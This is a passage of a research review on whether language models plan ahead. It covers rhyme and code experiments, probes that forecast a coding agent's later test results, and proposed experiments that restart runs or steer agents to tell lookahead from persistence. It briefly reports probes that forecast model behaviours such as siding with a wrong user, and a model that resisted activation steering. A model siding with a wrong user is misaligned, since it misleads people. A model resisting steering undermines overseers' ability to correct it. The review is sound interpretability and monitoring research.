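Nainani and colleagues turned the idea behind the rabbit experiment into a general test with two criteria. Suppose a model is about to write one token and will write a target token later. An internal feature counts as a plan for the target if it meets both:

- *Future-token encoding*: the feature's direction, passed through the model's output layer, ranks the target among the most favoured tokens.
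- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token between it and the target, and removes the target from the output.

If a feature promotes the target but has an effect only immediately before the target appears, the model is improvising. The researchers leave a case undecided if the target already occurs in the prompt, or if subtracting the feature makes the model produce nonsense.

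Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both criteria. One group of features responded to sounds and another to the compulsion in "had to grab". The two groups combined to produce "habit" only at the last word, so a good rhyme is not evidence of a plan.

The same model did seem to plan in some short programs. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 simple Python tasks that the model could solve. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1" and failed the task's test. In another task, suppressing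 a feature that promoted "2" made the model replace a correct formula with a recursive method that failed. On other tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

These code examples are less convincing than the Sokoban ones. A feature that promotes "1" might represent the idea of a second element, which the task description mentions and which is also useful for predicting the comma. Suppressing the feature would then remove information about the task, and the "1" would disappear as a side effect. A network is less likely to pass a test by accident if researchers replace one plan with another and check that the behaviour leads to the new goal, as they did with the routes in Sokoban.

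A feature can also promote a word that the model never writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, introduces a "Jacobian lens" that translates hidden states into words. For each word in the vocabulary, it estimates how much a hidden state would raise the model's tendency to produce that word now or later, averaged over many contexts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. "Halfway" describes the current state of the count, so even a method designed to find words a model might say later can pick up an estimate of the present, which is why the second criterion matters.

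*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a similarly strict condition, counting a representation as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that makes the word fit. Some models meet this condition in simple cases. They have features for a coming word such as "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the features changes the output. In couplets, which are harder, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering a model towards a chosen word can bring out some planning, and the effect is stronger in larger models.

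### Fourteen models at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* is the largest comparison of models on this question. In it, Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from three families on couplets. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, probes on ordinary text had not clearly outperformed word frequencies, but on couplets the probe at the line break did far better. It also outperformed probes at later positions in the second line, by a margin that grew with model size. Among the Gemma-3 models, the margin rose from 0.11 for the smallest (1 billion parameters) to 0.38 for the largest (27 billion).

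A line break could contain rhyme information only because attention has copied it from the last word of the first line, so Ma and Rui also patched the models. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, they ran the model on a version ending in "fear", copied the hidden states from one position into the original run, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for the largest model in each family and for the second-largest Gemma.

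| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In every other model, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7 per cent of attempts, although in several of those models the probes could predict the coming rhyme from that position. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma.

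In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Copying only the information that these heads carry from the last word changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of attempts, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the entire hidden state at the best single layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect. All these percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, so the contrast between the models is much more certain than the exact numbers.

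These results concern where a model stores its rhyme, which is slightly different from whether it plans. Ma and Rui checked whether the finished line had the new rhyme, but not whether the words leading up to it changed in preparation. Gemma might store only the sound to match at the line break and choose the word at the end of the second line. A model that doesn't use the line break could still choose a word before the second line begins and store it at the last word of the first line. Patching that position can't show whether it did, because the patch replaces the sound to be matched along with any plan.

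In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that they could redirect rhymes and answers to questions by steering many different models. According to Ma and Rui's summary of that work, most open models with up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues still say that the planning circuits they found parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The studies all show that an early internal state can control a later rhyme, but not how often a model has chosen a specific word by then.

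### How far is this from an edit 25 steps away?

The experiments cover a few networks and rather narrow tasks.

| Network | What it represents in advance | How far ahead | What changed under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Its own later moves | Third move, with weaker signs up to the seventh | The probability of the right first move |
| Sokoban agent | Routes for itself and the boxes | Up to the rest of the level | The route it took |
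| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rhyming word | About 6 tokens | The last word and the words before it |
| Gemma-2-2B | A token in a short program | 8 tokens in one example | The next token and the rest of the program |
| Gemma-3-27B | A rhyme | About 8 tokens | The rhyme of the finished line |

Twenty-five steps of a coding agent take up roughly 17,000 tokens, about two thousand times the distance between the line break and the rhyme, "rabbit". The model also reads only its own words between the line break and the rhyme, whereas a coding agent keeps receiving new information, so a detailed plan made at step 10 would often be useless by step 35.

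The Sokoban agent comes closest in the number of steps, because its levels can last more than a hundred. But it sees the whole board, every push has a predictable result, and a few dozen directions can describe a complete solution. It also learned from the outcomes of its own games, which an agent that plans badly loses. Language models learn first by predicting text, where many words need no preparation. Even when a line has to rhyme, most of the models that Ma and Rui tested seem to manage without a separate plan at the line break.

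A coding agent could still have a plan that determines whether its code passes, and a pass-or-fail probe might then detect the plan's likely result. Gemma-2-2B seems to plan a few tokens ahead, and the interventions so far make it plausible that a model does the same while writing an edit. Those experiments give little reason to expect that the model's hidden state already represents an edit it will make 25 steps later.

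## Which experiments can separate lookahead from persistence?

Persistence, task difficulty, self-judgement and lookahead can all give a probe the same AUC. To separate them, researchers need cases where the four explanations predict different results. Some tests only require rescoring existing runs. Others require new runs or changes to the hidden state, but they provide better evidence about planning.

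### Scoring only the cases where the label changes

Testing a probe only on flips, meaning states whose code will have changed status by the later step, removes persistence but can miss a genuine forecast. On flips, the later status is always the opposite of the present one, so a probe that detects only the present ranks the states backwards. Laguna's probe for the present had an AUC of 0.82 on Pro, so it would score about 0.18 on flips. A probe that combined a strong estimate of the present with a weaker but genuine forecast could also score below 0.5.

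A fairer test holds the present label fixed. It uses only states whose code fails now, and checks whether the probe ranks those whose code will pass 25 steps later above those whose code will still fail. All these states have the same present label, so a predictor that only repeats that label gets an AUC of 0.5.

Difficulty could still explain a higher score, since an agent is more likely to repair failing code soon if the bug is easy. Comparing only states from the same task controls for this. The states should also match in step number and number of failing tests, so that progress can't explain the score. The agent's judgement of its own code could raise or lower the score, because an agent may be more likely to repair failing code that it doubts.

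These restrictions use up data quickly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the within-task AUC when a probe is only guessing:

*σ* = √[Σ *PN*(*P* + *N* + 1) / 12] / Σ *PN*

Here *P* and *N* are the numbers of failures and successes on each task, and the sums run over all tasks. A test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an AUC that is 2.8*σ* above 0.5. With five failures and five successes on each of 100 tasks, that AUC is 0.554. Detecting an AUC of 0.53 would take about 320 such tasks. In the data that Silva and colleagues released, Laguna's runs on Pro are the most promising for this test, because 5,273 of the 6,921 runs have at least two edits.

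### Using the present probe to predict the future

Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each horizon. A simple extra test is to apply the *k* = 0 probe, unchanged, to the labels 25 steps later. If the hidden state predicts the future only through the present label, the probe trained at *k* = 25 should rank states no better than the *k* = 0 probe. The *k* = 0 probe may even do slightly better, because later label flips add noise to the other probe's training labels.

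If the new probe is clearly better, it must use information that matters more for the future than for the present. This could be a plan or the difficulty of the task. The further ahead the probe predicts, the less informative the present label becomes, so the best probe should give more weight to anything that stays constant during the run, such as difficulty. This comparison therefore also needs to be repeated within tasks.

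It is tempting to compare the two probes' weights directly, but this can be misleading. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together. One probe might use only the first number and the other only the second. Their directions would be at right angles, yet they would rank every state identically. A better measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores before the squeezing function:

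*r* = *w*₀ᵀΣ*w*₂₅ / √[(*w*₀ᵀΣ*w*₀)(*w*₂₅ᵀΣ*w*₂₅)]

*w*₀ and *w*₂₅ are the two sets of weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. Training two *k* = 0 probes on different halves of the tasks would show how high *r* gets when both probes have the same target.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, made a similar comparison on four models that reason in writing before they answer. They studied six behaviours, such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. They cut each response after every sentence, let the model continue from each cut ten times, and used the share of continuations with the behaviour as the label. Linear probes trained on states from the whole response were 64 to 91 per cent accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Linear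 probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, did much worse on earlier states, though the gap shrank towards the end of the reasoning.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. But the probe trained on final answers was not trained on states from the middle of the reasoning, so it may have failed only because those states differ from its training data. The baselines, random guessing and the average rate, don't use the prompt, so the better probe might only have detected which prompts tend to produce refusals. Even if it detected something about the particular response, this could be the model's present leaning, which may simply persist. The coding-agent data avoid the first problem because the *k* = 0 probe is trained on states from throughout the run.

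### Restarting many runs from one saved state

A single run gives a noisy label, because an agent with a 70 per cent chance of fixing a bug can still fail if sampling happens to produce an unhelpful token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens that switched GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in a final answer. Until sampling has produced such a token, no hidden state can contain the outcome.

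This limits how well even a perfect probe can score. Suppose half of all states have a 30 per cent chance of leading to passing code and the other half a 70 per cent chance. A probe that identified every state's chance exactly would have an AUC of only 0.70. Laguna's AUC of 0.65 at 25 steps on Pro might therefore be close to the best possible score or far below it.

Restarts can show whether a probe detects lookahead or persistence. Researchers would save the agent's text and files at step *t*, continue the run 20 times from that point, and count how many continuations have passing code at step *t* + 25. They could then compare the probe's score with this pass rate instead of with a single outcome, which may be due to luck.

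The most useful cases are those where the pass rate changes but the code doesn't. For example, the rate might rise from 20 to 70 per cent when the agent opens the file that contains the bug. The task and the present label don't change, so a probe that detects only difficulty or label persistence should give the same score, while one that detects a plan for the fix should give a higher score. But the probe might respond to the file's contents rather than to a plan, just as a person reading the log could see that the agent had found the right file.

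Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested for this by giving the same text to a second model. They restarted Llama-3.2 3B at each token of its answers to ten algebra problems and measured the distribution of its final answers. A linear probe on Llama's hidden states predicted this distribution with an error of 0.11 (0 is perfect). A probe on the hidden states of the second model, Gemma-2 2B, had an error of 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer had an error of 0.85.

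Most of the information was evidently available from the text, but Llama's own states seemed to add some. That evidence is limited, because Llama is the larger model and might represent the text better. Zur and colleagues also tested each probe on other tokens from the response it was trained on. The distribution often changes little from one token to the next, so a probe could do well by recognising that part of the response.

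Restarts take a lot of compute, and the estimates they give are still somewhat noisy. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70 per cent chance of complying with a request, while one that began "Alright, so I need to" had a 40 per cent chance. With ten continuations each, that is seven against four, a difference that chance could easily produce. For a coding agent, 20 continuations of 25 steps each would take about 350,000 tokens for every saved state.

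### Forecasts of what would happen on a rerun

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) define two useful targets of this kind. "Rerun consistency" is the chance that a model will give the same answer if it starts again from the same prompt. "Counterfactual sensitivity" is how much less often it gives that answer when a particular part of the prompt is missing. They estimated these values by running each original and shortened prompt ten times, then trained a copy of the model to predict both values from one complete response.

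For Qwen3.5-2B, the trained copy's predictions of rerun consistency had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the measured values. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same responses without training on the task, reached 0.224 and 0.267. Even a capable reader can therefore be a weak baseline if it has not learned which outcomes tend to follow a particular model's text.

This does not mean that the original model had already computed the forecast. Training changed the copy's weights, so the copy could learn to do the computation itself. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the main model in the study, these are the rank correlations for rerun consistency:

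| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Retrained copy of OLMo, full response | 0.568 |
| Same, given only the prompt | 0.348 |
| Unchanged OLMo with a small trained reader | 0.475 |
| Same architecture, trained from random weights | 0.477 |

Only the forecaster with the unchanged model resembles a probe, and it did no better than a network trained from scratch. The prompt alone also provided a good part of the signal, as expected if some questions consistently produce unstable answers.

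These reruns start from the prompt, so they can't show when during a response the outcome became likely. A test for coding agents should restart partway through a run. Researchers could adapt counterfactual sensitivity by deleting one earlier message, such as the agent's written plan, and measuring how much the pass rate changes.

### Letting another agent make the next edits

An estimate of the present code helps with prediction no matter which agent edits the code next, whereas a plan helps predict only the edits of the agent that formed it or of another agent with a similar plan. Researchers could therefore use a probe to make a forecast from Laguna's hidden state, hand the files to a different agent, and check whether the forecast is still accurate 25 steps later.

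If the probe detects only the present state, it should predict both agents' results equally well, provided both change the label equally often. If it detects task difficulty, it should do only slightly worse on the other agent's results, because different agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If it detects Laguna's plan, it should do much worse on them. If it detects Laguna's judgement of its own work, the drop should be smaller than for a plan, since Laguna's doubts affect whether Laguna keeps editing but not what another agent does.

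Laguna's state might also contain information about its own skill at this kind of bug, which would be less useful for predicting a different model's outcomes. A fresh copy of Laguna, given only the task and the current files, is a better substitute because it has the same skill. However, the fresh copy might form the same plan, which would hide lookahead. It would also lack facts that the first copy had discovered, which could make persistence look like lookahead. Giving it a list of the files the first copy had opened would reduce that problem but not remove it.

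Other studies keep the acting model fixed and change which model is used to predict its outcomes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on other models' states. On full test sets, the model's own states gave little advantage in predicting whether it would answer factual questions correctly, and none for mathematical ones. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict each other's correctness on a multiple-choice exam. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama predicted its own.

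These results suggest that any good reader can pick up most of what predicts correctness. They don't rule out private plans, because two models that mostly fail on the same questions will look interchangeable on average. A swap is most informative on tasks where the two models' results differ.

### Changing the future that the model represents

None of the tests so far shows that the agent uses what the probe detects. To show that, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch what the agent does, as they did in experiments on Sokoban routes and rhymes.

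The change should affect the represented future but not the estimate of the present. One way is to take the direction of the 25-step probe and remove the part that it shares with the *k* = 0 probe:

*v* = *w*₂₅ − [(*w*₂₅ · *w*₀) / (*w*₀ · *w*₀)] *w*₀

Adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden state changes the 25-step score but leaves the *k* = 0 score unchanged. The model may estimate the present differently from the probe, so researchers should also ask a copy of the changed model whether the code would pass its tests now.

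A direction for "pass" is still a poor test of planning, because it might make the agent more confident or persistent without representing any particular edit. It would be better to train a probe to predict which file the agent will edit next, find states from which some restarts edit one file and some edit another, and write one of those choices into the hidden state. If the agent then edits that file and its estimate of the current code stays the same, lookahead is the natural explanation. A changed estimate of difficulty or confidence might make the agent work longer or stop earlier, but it shouldn't send the agent to the chosen file.

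A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a plan that the model has already committed to may be real and still be very hard to change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by changing their hidden states. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly stopped, corrected itself and returned to the topic while the change was still active. Timing also matters. In one example from Zur and colleagues, a model was working out whether a sale made a profit or a loss. The researchers could often steer it towards the correct answer, "3% profit", until it wrote the word "loss", after which steering almost always failed.

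Steering can also damage the text. Kortukov and colleagues found that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made its text less predictable to a language model in 9 of 12 cases, which is a common sign of lower quality. They also tested a method that doesn't alter the hidden states. The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and software keeps the one whose hidden state gives the highest or lowest forecast of the behaviour. The same model preferred a smaller immediate reward in 89 per cent of responses when the selection favoured that preference and 5 per cent when it opposed it, compared with 46 per cent without selection.

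This is good evidence that the forecasts are useful, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the represented future, because the selected sentences could change the behaviour by themselves. For example, a model that has just written an argument for taking the money now will probably do so.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the probe detects only one thing. A real probe may combine several, which would give intermediate results.

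| Test | Persistence | Difficulty | Self-judgement | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only states with the same present label | AUC of 0.5 | Above 0.5 overall, 0.5 within a task | Above or below 0.5 | Above 0.5, even within a task |
| Apply the *k* = 0 probe 25 steps ahead | As good as a new probe | Worse than a new probe overall, but not within a task | About as good, unless doubt leads to repairs | Worse than a new probe, even within a task |
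| Restart from states where the code is the same but the pass rate differs | Same score | Same score | New score only if the agent reassesses its code | Score follows the pass rate |
| Let a fresh copy make the next edits | No loss | No loss | Some loss | Large loss |
| Write in a different next edit | No change in edits | Perhaps more or less effort | Perhaps an earlier or later stop | The agent makes the new edit |

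### How one study of unchosen paths changed its design

Sion's *Before the Choice* tests whether a model represents the path it is about to reject, and it shows how much can go wrong in designing such a test. Each "world" is a set of written rules that connect named states. Two actions, A and B, lead along separate paths to different rewards, and the model has to name the better action. Sion screened four models and used Gemma-4-31B, the only one that did the task reliably.

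In the original plan, a probe would identify the last state on the unchosen path. In all 300 trial worlds, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so anyone could find it without following a path. Sion changed the target to the second state on the unchosen path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

A prediction counted as correct only if the probe was right in both of two related worlds, so independent guessing would succeed about 2.8 per cent of the time. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0 per cent, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice scored 19.5 per cent. The probe failed the criterion Sion had set in advance. Comparing it only with guessing would not have shown how much can be predicted from the text.

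The failure was little evidence about Gemma, because the probe could not even identify states that the prompt named explicitly. It matched the model's hidden state to a representation of each candidate's name taken out of context. When Sion instead used representations from where the names occur in the prompt, accuracy on pairs rose to about 0.69.

That apparent success had another possible explanation. Only two states were at the second level, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the chosen one and pick the other by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818, higher than the 0.688 of the probe that decoded the unchosen state directly. More data would not have helped, because the design couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

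The next design added a fork to the unchosen path. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and in a matched world the two branches swapped roles. The chosen action and the list of candidates stayed the same. In the decisive condition, the rules that differed came after the candidates' names in the prompt, so the representations of the names were bitwise identical in both worlds. A decoder that used only the choice and those representations had to give the same answer in both worlds, so it could be right in at most one.

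Sion also corrected the null model, the calculation of what a probe would score without any information. The plan was to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to treat 25 per cent as chance. But an uninformed probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds is either right in both or wrong in both, so it succeeds half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the original test every time. Sion switched to accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 50 per cent, and tested averages over families of related worlds. In new simulations, the corrected test gave false positives in about 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of cases, as intended.

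Sion required the probe to pass easier tests before interpreting a failure on the unchosen path. At first, the probe identified a state on the chosen path only 39.9 per cent of the time, below the required 80 per cent, so Sion treated the main result as inconclusive. With more training data, the probe scored 0.886 on this test and 0.756 on identifying how the chosen path continued. On the unchosen path, in the decisive condition, it scored 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557).

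This failure is much more informative than the first, but it still doesn't show that Gemma lacks a representation of the unchosen path. The probe read one layer at one position, just before the answer, and could detect only certain relationships between the hidden state and the candidates. The easier tests show that it could find information about the chosen path, but the model might store the unchosen path differently. The interval is also consistent with a small effect. If the true accuracy was about 0.52, a new test with 600 families would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so Sion didn't run one.

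The probe also outperformed two other decoders when the differing rules came before the candidates' names. It scored 0.703, compared with 0.445 for a decoder that used only the representations of the names and 0.487 for one that also used the chosen action. The hidden state before the answer therefore seems to add information when combined with the names, but this doesn't show what the hidden state contains by itself. The result also doesn't establish lookahead, because the model could encode how the rules connect the states without following either path.

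### A protocol for the coding-agent data

The first stage needs no new runs. Researchers would take Laguna's runs on Pro, hold out whole projects for testing, and use one hidden state per step instead of one for every fifth token. They would count how often the label changes over 25 steps and calculate the persistence baseline. Then they would test how well the *k* = 0 probe and a new 25-step probe predict the later labels, first on all states and then only on pairs of states from the same task, at similar steps, where the code currently fails. They would score states from before the first edit separately.

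A baseline trained on the visible text should get the same test. *Continue or Restart?* trained a small language model to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of a coding run. Its within-task AUC on 32,406 attempts was 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). In the study's main dataset, about 88 per cent of runs had already executed tests by that point, and a third had edited the code. If a probe on hidden states did clearly better at a similar stage, it would be detecting something that this text-based model had missed.

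The same study suggests how to handle a null result. It tested whether the AUC lay inside a chosen range around 0.5, such as 0.47 to 0.53. Passing this test supports a stronger conclusion than a nonsignificant difference does, because it rules out all but small effects for that predictor.

In the second stage, researchers would restart runs from several saved states per task, all with failing code and at similar steps. From each state, the original agent would continue 20 times, and a fresh copy would take over the files 20 times. The invented numbers below show two possible results for four states from one task. Each number is how many of the 20 continuations have passing code 25 steps later.

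| State | Probe's score for passing | Result 1: same agent | Result 1: fresh copy | Result 2: same agent | Result 2: fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| C | 0.4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| D | 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| AUC over all continuations | | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Result 1 favours persistence, because the probe's scores differ a lot between the four states but the pass rates hardly differ. If the new 25-step probe and the reused *k* = 0 probe both had an AUC of 0.65 (also invented) on all states together, the new probe would have predicted the future across the whole dataset but added nothing once the present label and the task were fixed.

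Result 2 favours lookahead. The probe predicts how often the same agent will succeed but not how often a fresh copy will, although the code is the same for both. This pattern would have to hold over many tasks, since four states could fit it by chance. Even then, the probe could be detecting knowledge instead of a plan, because the first agent might have learned something useful that the fresh copy didn't know, such as which function causes the bug.

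The third stage tests this possibility. Researchers would choose states where the agent has found two suspicious files and edited neither, so that a probe can't identify which it will edit next by elimination. Suppose the agent edits the first file in 9 of 20 restarts. The researchers then write "first file" into its hidden state, using a direction learned on other tasks, and restart it another 20 times. If it now edits the first file in 10 restarts, the test provides no evidence that the agent uses the representation. If it edits the first file in 18, and its estimate of whether the present code passes stays the same, the representation has guided a later edit. Repeating the test with "second file" and with random directions would show whether the effect depends on the particular plan or whether any disturbance produces it.

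## Why have first interpretations been revised?

Researchers have reinterpreted several results that first looked like planning, usually after someone added a comparison that the original study lacked. The simplest such comparison is with a baseline that scores above chance. A well-known study of brain activity before spoken words instead compared its results with shuffled data, which a prediction can beat by using almost any regularity in language.

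Pooling different tasks can mislead in a similar way. *Continue or Restart?* scored coding runs by how often other attempts at the same task had succeeded. These scores had an AUC of 0.97 when tasks were pooled but 0.50 within tasks. Adding counts of the agent's actions over the first 5,000 tokens changed neither figure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they reanalyzed agent runs.

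Sometimes a probe's target is already in the text or is about to be written. Kirin described one probe as strictly pre-answer, then discovered that its target was already in the text. A model weighing several options names them as it goes, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first stated that answer, but scored 0.857 one token before. When the model was about to name an option partway through its reasoning, a probe recovered that option far better than the eventual answer. With a different model, task and type of probe, the eventual answer was recovered better than the option about to be named, so the problem isn't universal.

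A result from one model may not hold for others. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to choose a rhyme at the line break, but Ma and Rui later tested 14 open models and found only one that relied much on that position.

The word "planning" can also cover several claims. Silva and colleagues introduce the latent programming horizon as how far ahead an agent plans, then define it as the ability to predict a later program's properties from the hidden state. By that definition, a probe that only repeats the present label as its prediction would count as evidence of planning.

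### A robot on a grid

Silva and colleagues cite earlier work on a much simpler programming task as evidence that models encode the future states of programs. In that work, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million parameters to write short programs for Karel, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Karel has five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each prompt shows five starting grids and the finished grid that the program should produce from each. After training on a million random programs, the model wrote a correct program for 96.4 per cent of new prompts.

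The training text never shows the intermediate grids, but Jin and Rinard trained a linear probe that could often decode from the model's hidden states which way the robot faced after the commands written so far. Other probes predicted its direction one and two commands later. Accuracy started at chance and rose almost in step with the model's ability to write correct programs. Jin and Rinard concluded that language models can learn meaning from text alone, and that this model represented the meaning of commands it had not yet written.

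Unusually, they also tested for persistence. Three of the five commands leave the robot's direction unchanged, so its present direction is a fairly good guess at the next one. Predictions from the true present direction could be right at most 62.2 per cent of the time one command ahead and 40.7 per cent two commands ahead. When a probe had identified the present direction correctly, the probes for future directions were right 68.4 and 61.0 per cent of the time.

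That rules out simple persistence, but the probe could still have relied on information from the prompt. The prompt shows the robot's direction in each finished grid, and the programs the model wrote averaged only about 1.6 commands, so the robot's state one or two commands ahead was often its final state. A probe could predict that final state if the model's hidden state contained the goal from the prompt but didn't represent the commands that lead there.

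### Could the probe be doing the work?

A different objection applies even to the probe for the present state. The model's hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. Because the probe trains on the correct directions, it might learn to follow the commands and work out the direction itself.

Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean to test whether the model's hidden states held more than a list of commands. For example, they let "turn right" mean "move", ran the model's programs again under the new rules, and trained a new probe to predict the new results from the old hidden states. If those states held only a list of commands, the new probe should do about as well as the original one. If they already encoded where the robot was under the original rules, the new probe should do worse. A control task with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's,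 couldn't test this, because random labels destroy the way commands combine.

The control was already in the 2023 version, with one set of new rules. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, the version published in 2024, has two. One only swaps left and right, and the other reassigns all five commands. These are the scores for the present state, in per cent:

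| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, so the model seems to do some of the interpreting. How much is less clear, because the two-layer network lost only 1.7 points when left and right were reversed. This suggests that a flexible probe can do much of the interpreting itself.

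The control is weaker evidence about future states than about the present one. When all commands were reassigned, the two-layer probe lost 11.6 points when predicting two commands ahead, nearly twice its loss for the present. But under the new rules, the robot's final state no longer matches the finished grids in the prompt. The new probe may have done worse partly because it could no longer use those grids as a shortcut.

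### How the claim changed

The 2023 version tried to refute two broad hypotheses, that language models trained only to predict the next token can do no more than repeat surface patterns and that they can't assign meaning to text. A workshop version was titled *Can Chatbots "Understand"?*. The 2024 version tests one narrower hypothesis, that such models of code do not model the formal semantics of the programming language. Formal semantics here means the rules for what each command does to the grid, which the experiments had measured from the start.

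The claim about the future changed less, although the new results were harder to reconcile with it. In the 2024 version, the model trained on longer programs (six to ten commands), and the probes also had to predict the robot's position and whether it faced an obstacle. Jin and Rinard compared the probes with a baseline that is given the true present state and predicts no change.

| Predictor | Present | One command ahead | Two commands ahead |
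|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| True present state, carried forward | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The baseline is more accurate than every probe at predicting one command ahead, and only the two-layer network beats it at two commands ahead, by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard still conclude that the model encodes what it "intends" to say, partly because the baseline's accuracy falls faster than the probes' as they predict further ahead.

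That argument is stronger than the small margin suggests. The baseline is given the true present state, while the two-layer network decodes it correctly only 82.3 per cent of the time. If the network only carried that imperfect estimate forward, and its errors were unrelated to the robot's movements, it would score roughly 70 per cent one command ahead and 65 per cent two ahead. It scored 79.2 and 77.3 per cent. The hidden states therefore probably contain information about the future beyond the present state, but that information could still be the goal given in the prompt. One could distinguish a plan from the goal by testing the probes only on states well before the end of the program, using prompts that several different programs would satisfy.

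### Brain activity before a word is heard

Neuroscientists have had a very similar argument about whether the brain predicts words. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. For each moment before and after a word began, they fitted a linear regression to predict brain activity from the word's vector, and tested it on other words.

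The regression worked best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it did better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. The correlation stayed around zero with shuffled vectors. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain continually predicts the next word.

Neighbouring words are related, so the researchers removed the information that each word's vector shared with the previous word's vector. In another test, they gave each word a random vector and removed repeated pairs of words. The effect remained in both tests.

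The strongest evidence came from words that the language model GPT-2 guessed wrong. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2 expects "ocean", but the podcast continues with "rainforest". Before such a word, listeners' brain activity matched GPT-2's guess better than the actual word, and afterwards it matched the word they heard, as one would expect if they had made the same wrong guess.

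### A recording that cannot predict

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) began by reproducing the main effect in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. One dataset came from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Their brain activity was related to the next word before it began, and more strongly when the word was predictable.

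The researchers then replaced the brain data with the sound of the audiobook. A sound recording can't predict anything, yet both effects appeared again. The vector for "Holmes" helps predict the sound before it, because that sound is often "Sherlock". If a listener's brain is still responding to "Sherlock", the vector for "Holmes" will help predict that response too, whether or not the brain expects "Holmes".

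The corrections that Goldstein and colleagues used did not remove the effects from the sound. A vector still identifies the word "Holmes" after the previous word's information is taken out, so the regression can learn again which sounds tend to come before that word. Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem when they analysed the podcast from the original study.

A second MEG dataset supports this explanation. Its 27 participants heard computer-generated speech, in which the sound before a predictable word was not easier to predict. Their brain activity didn't reliably show the advantage for predictable words either.

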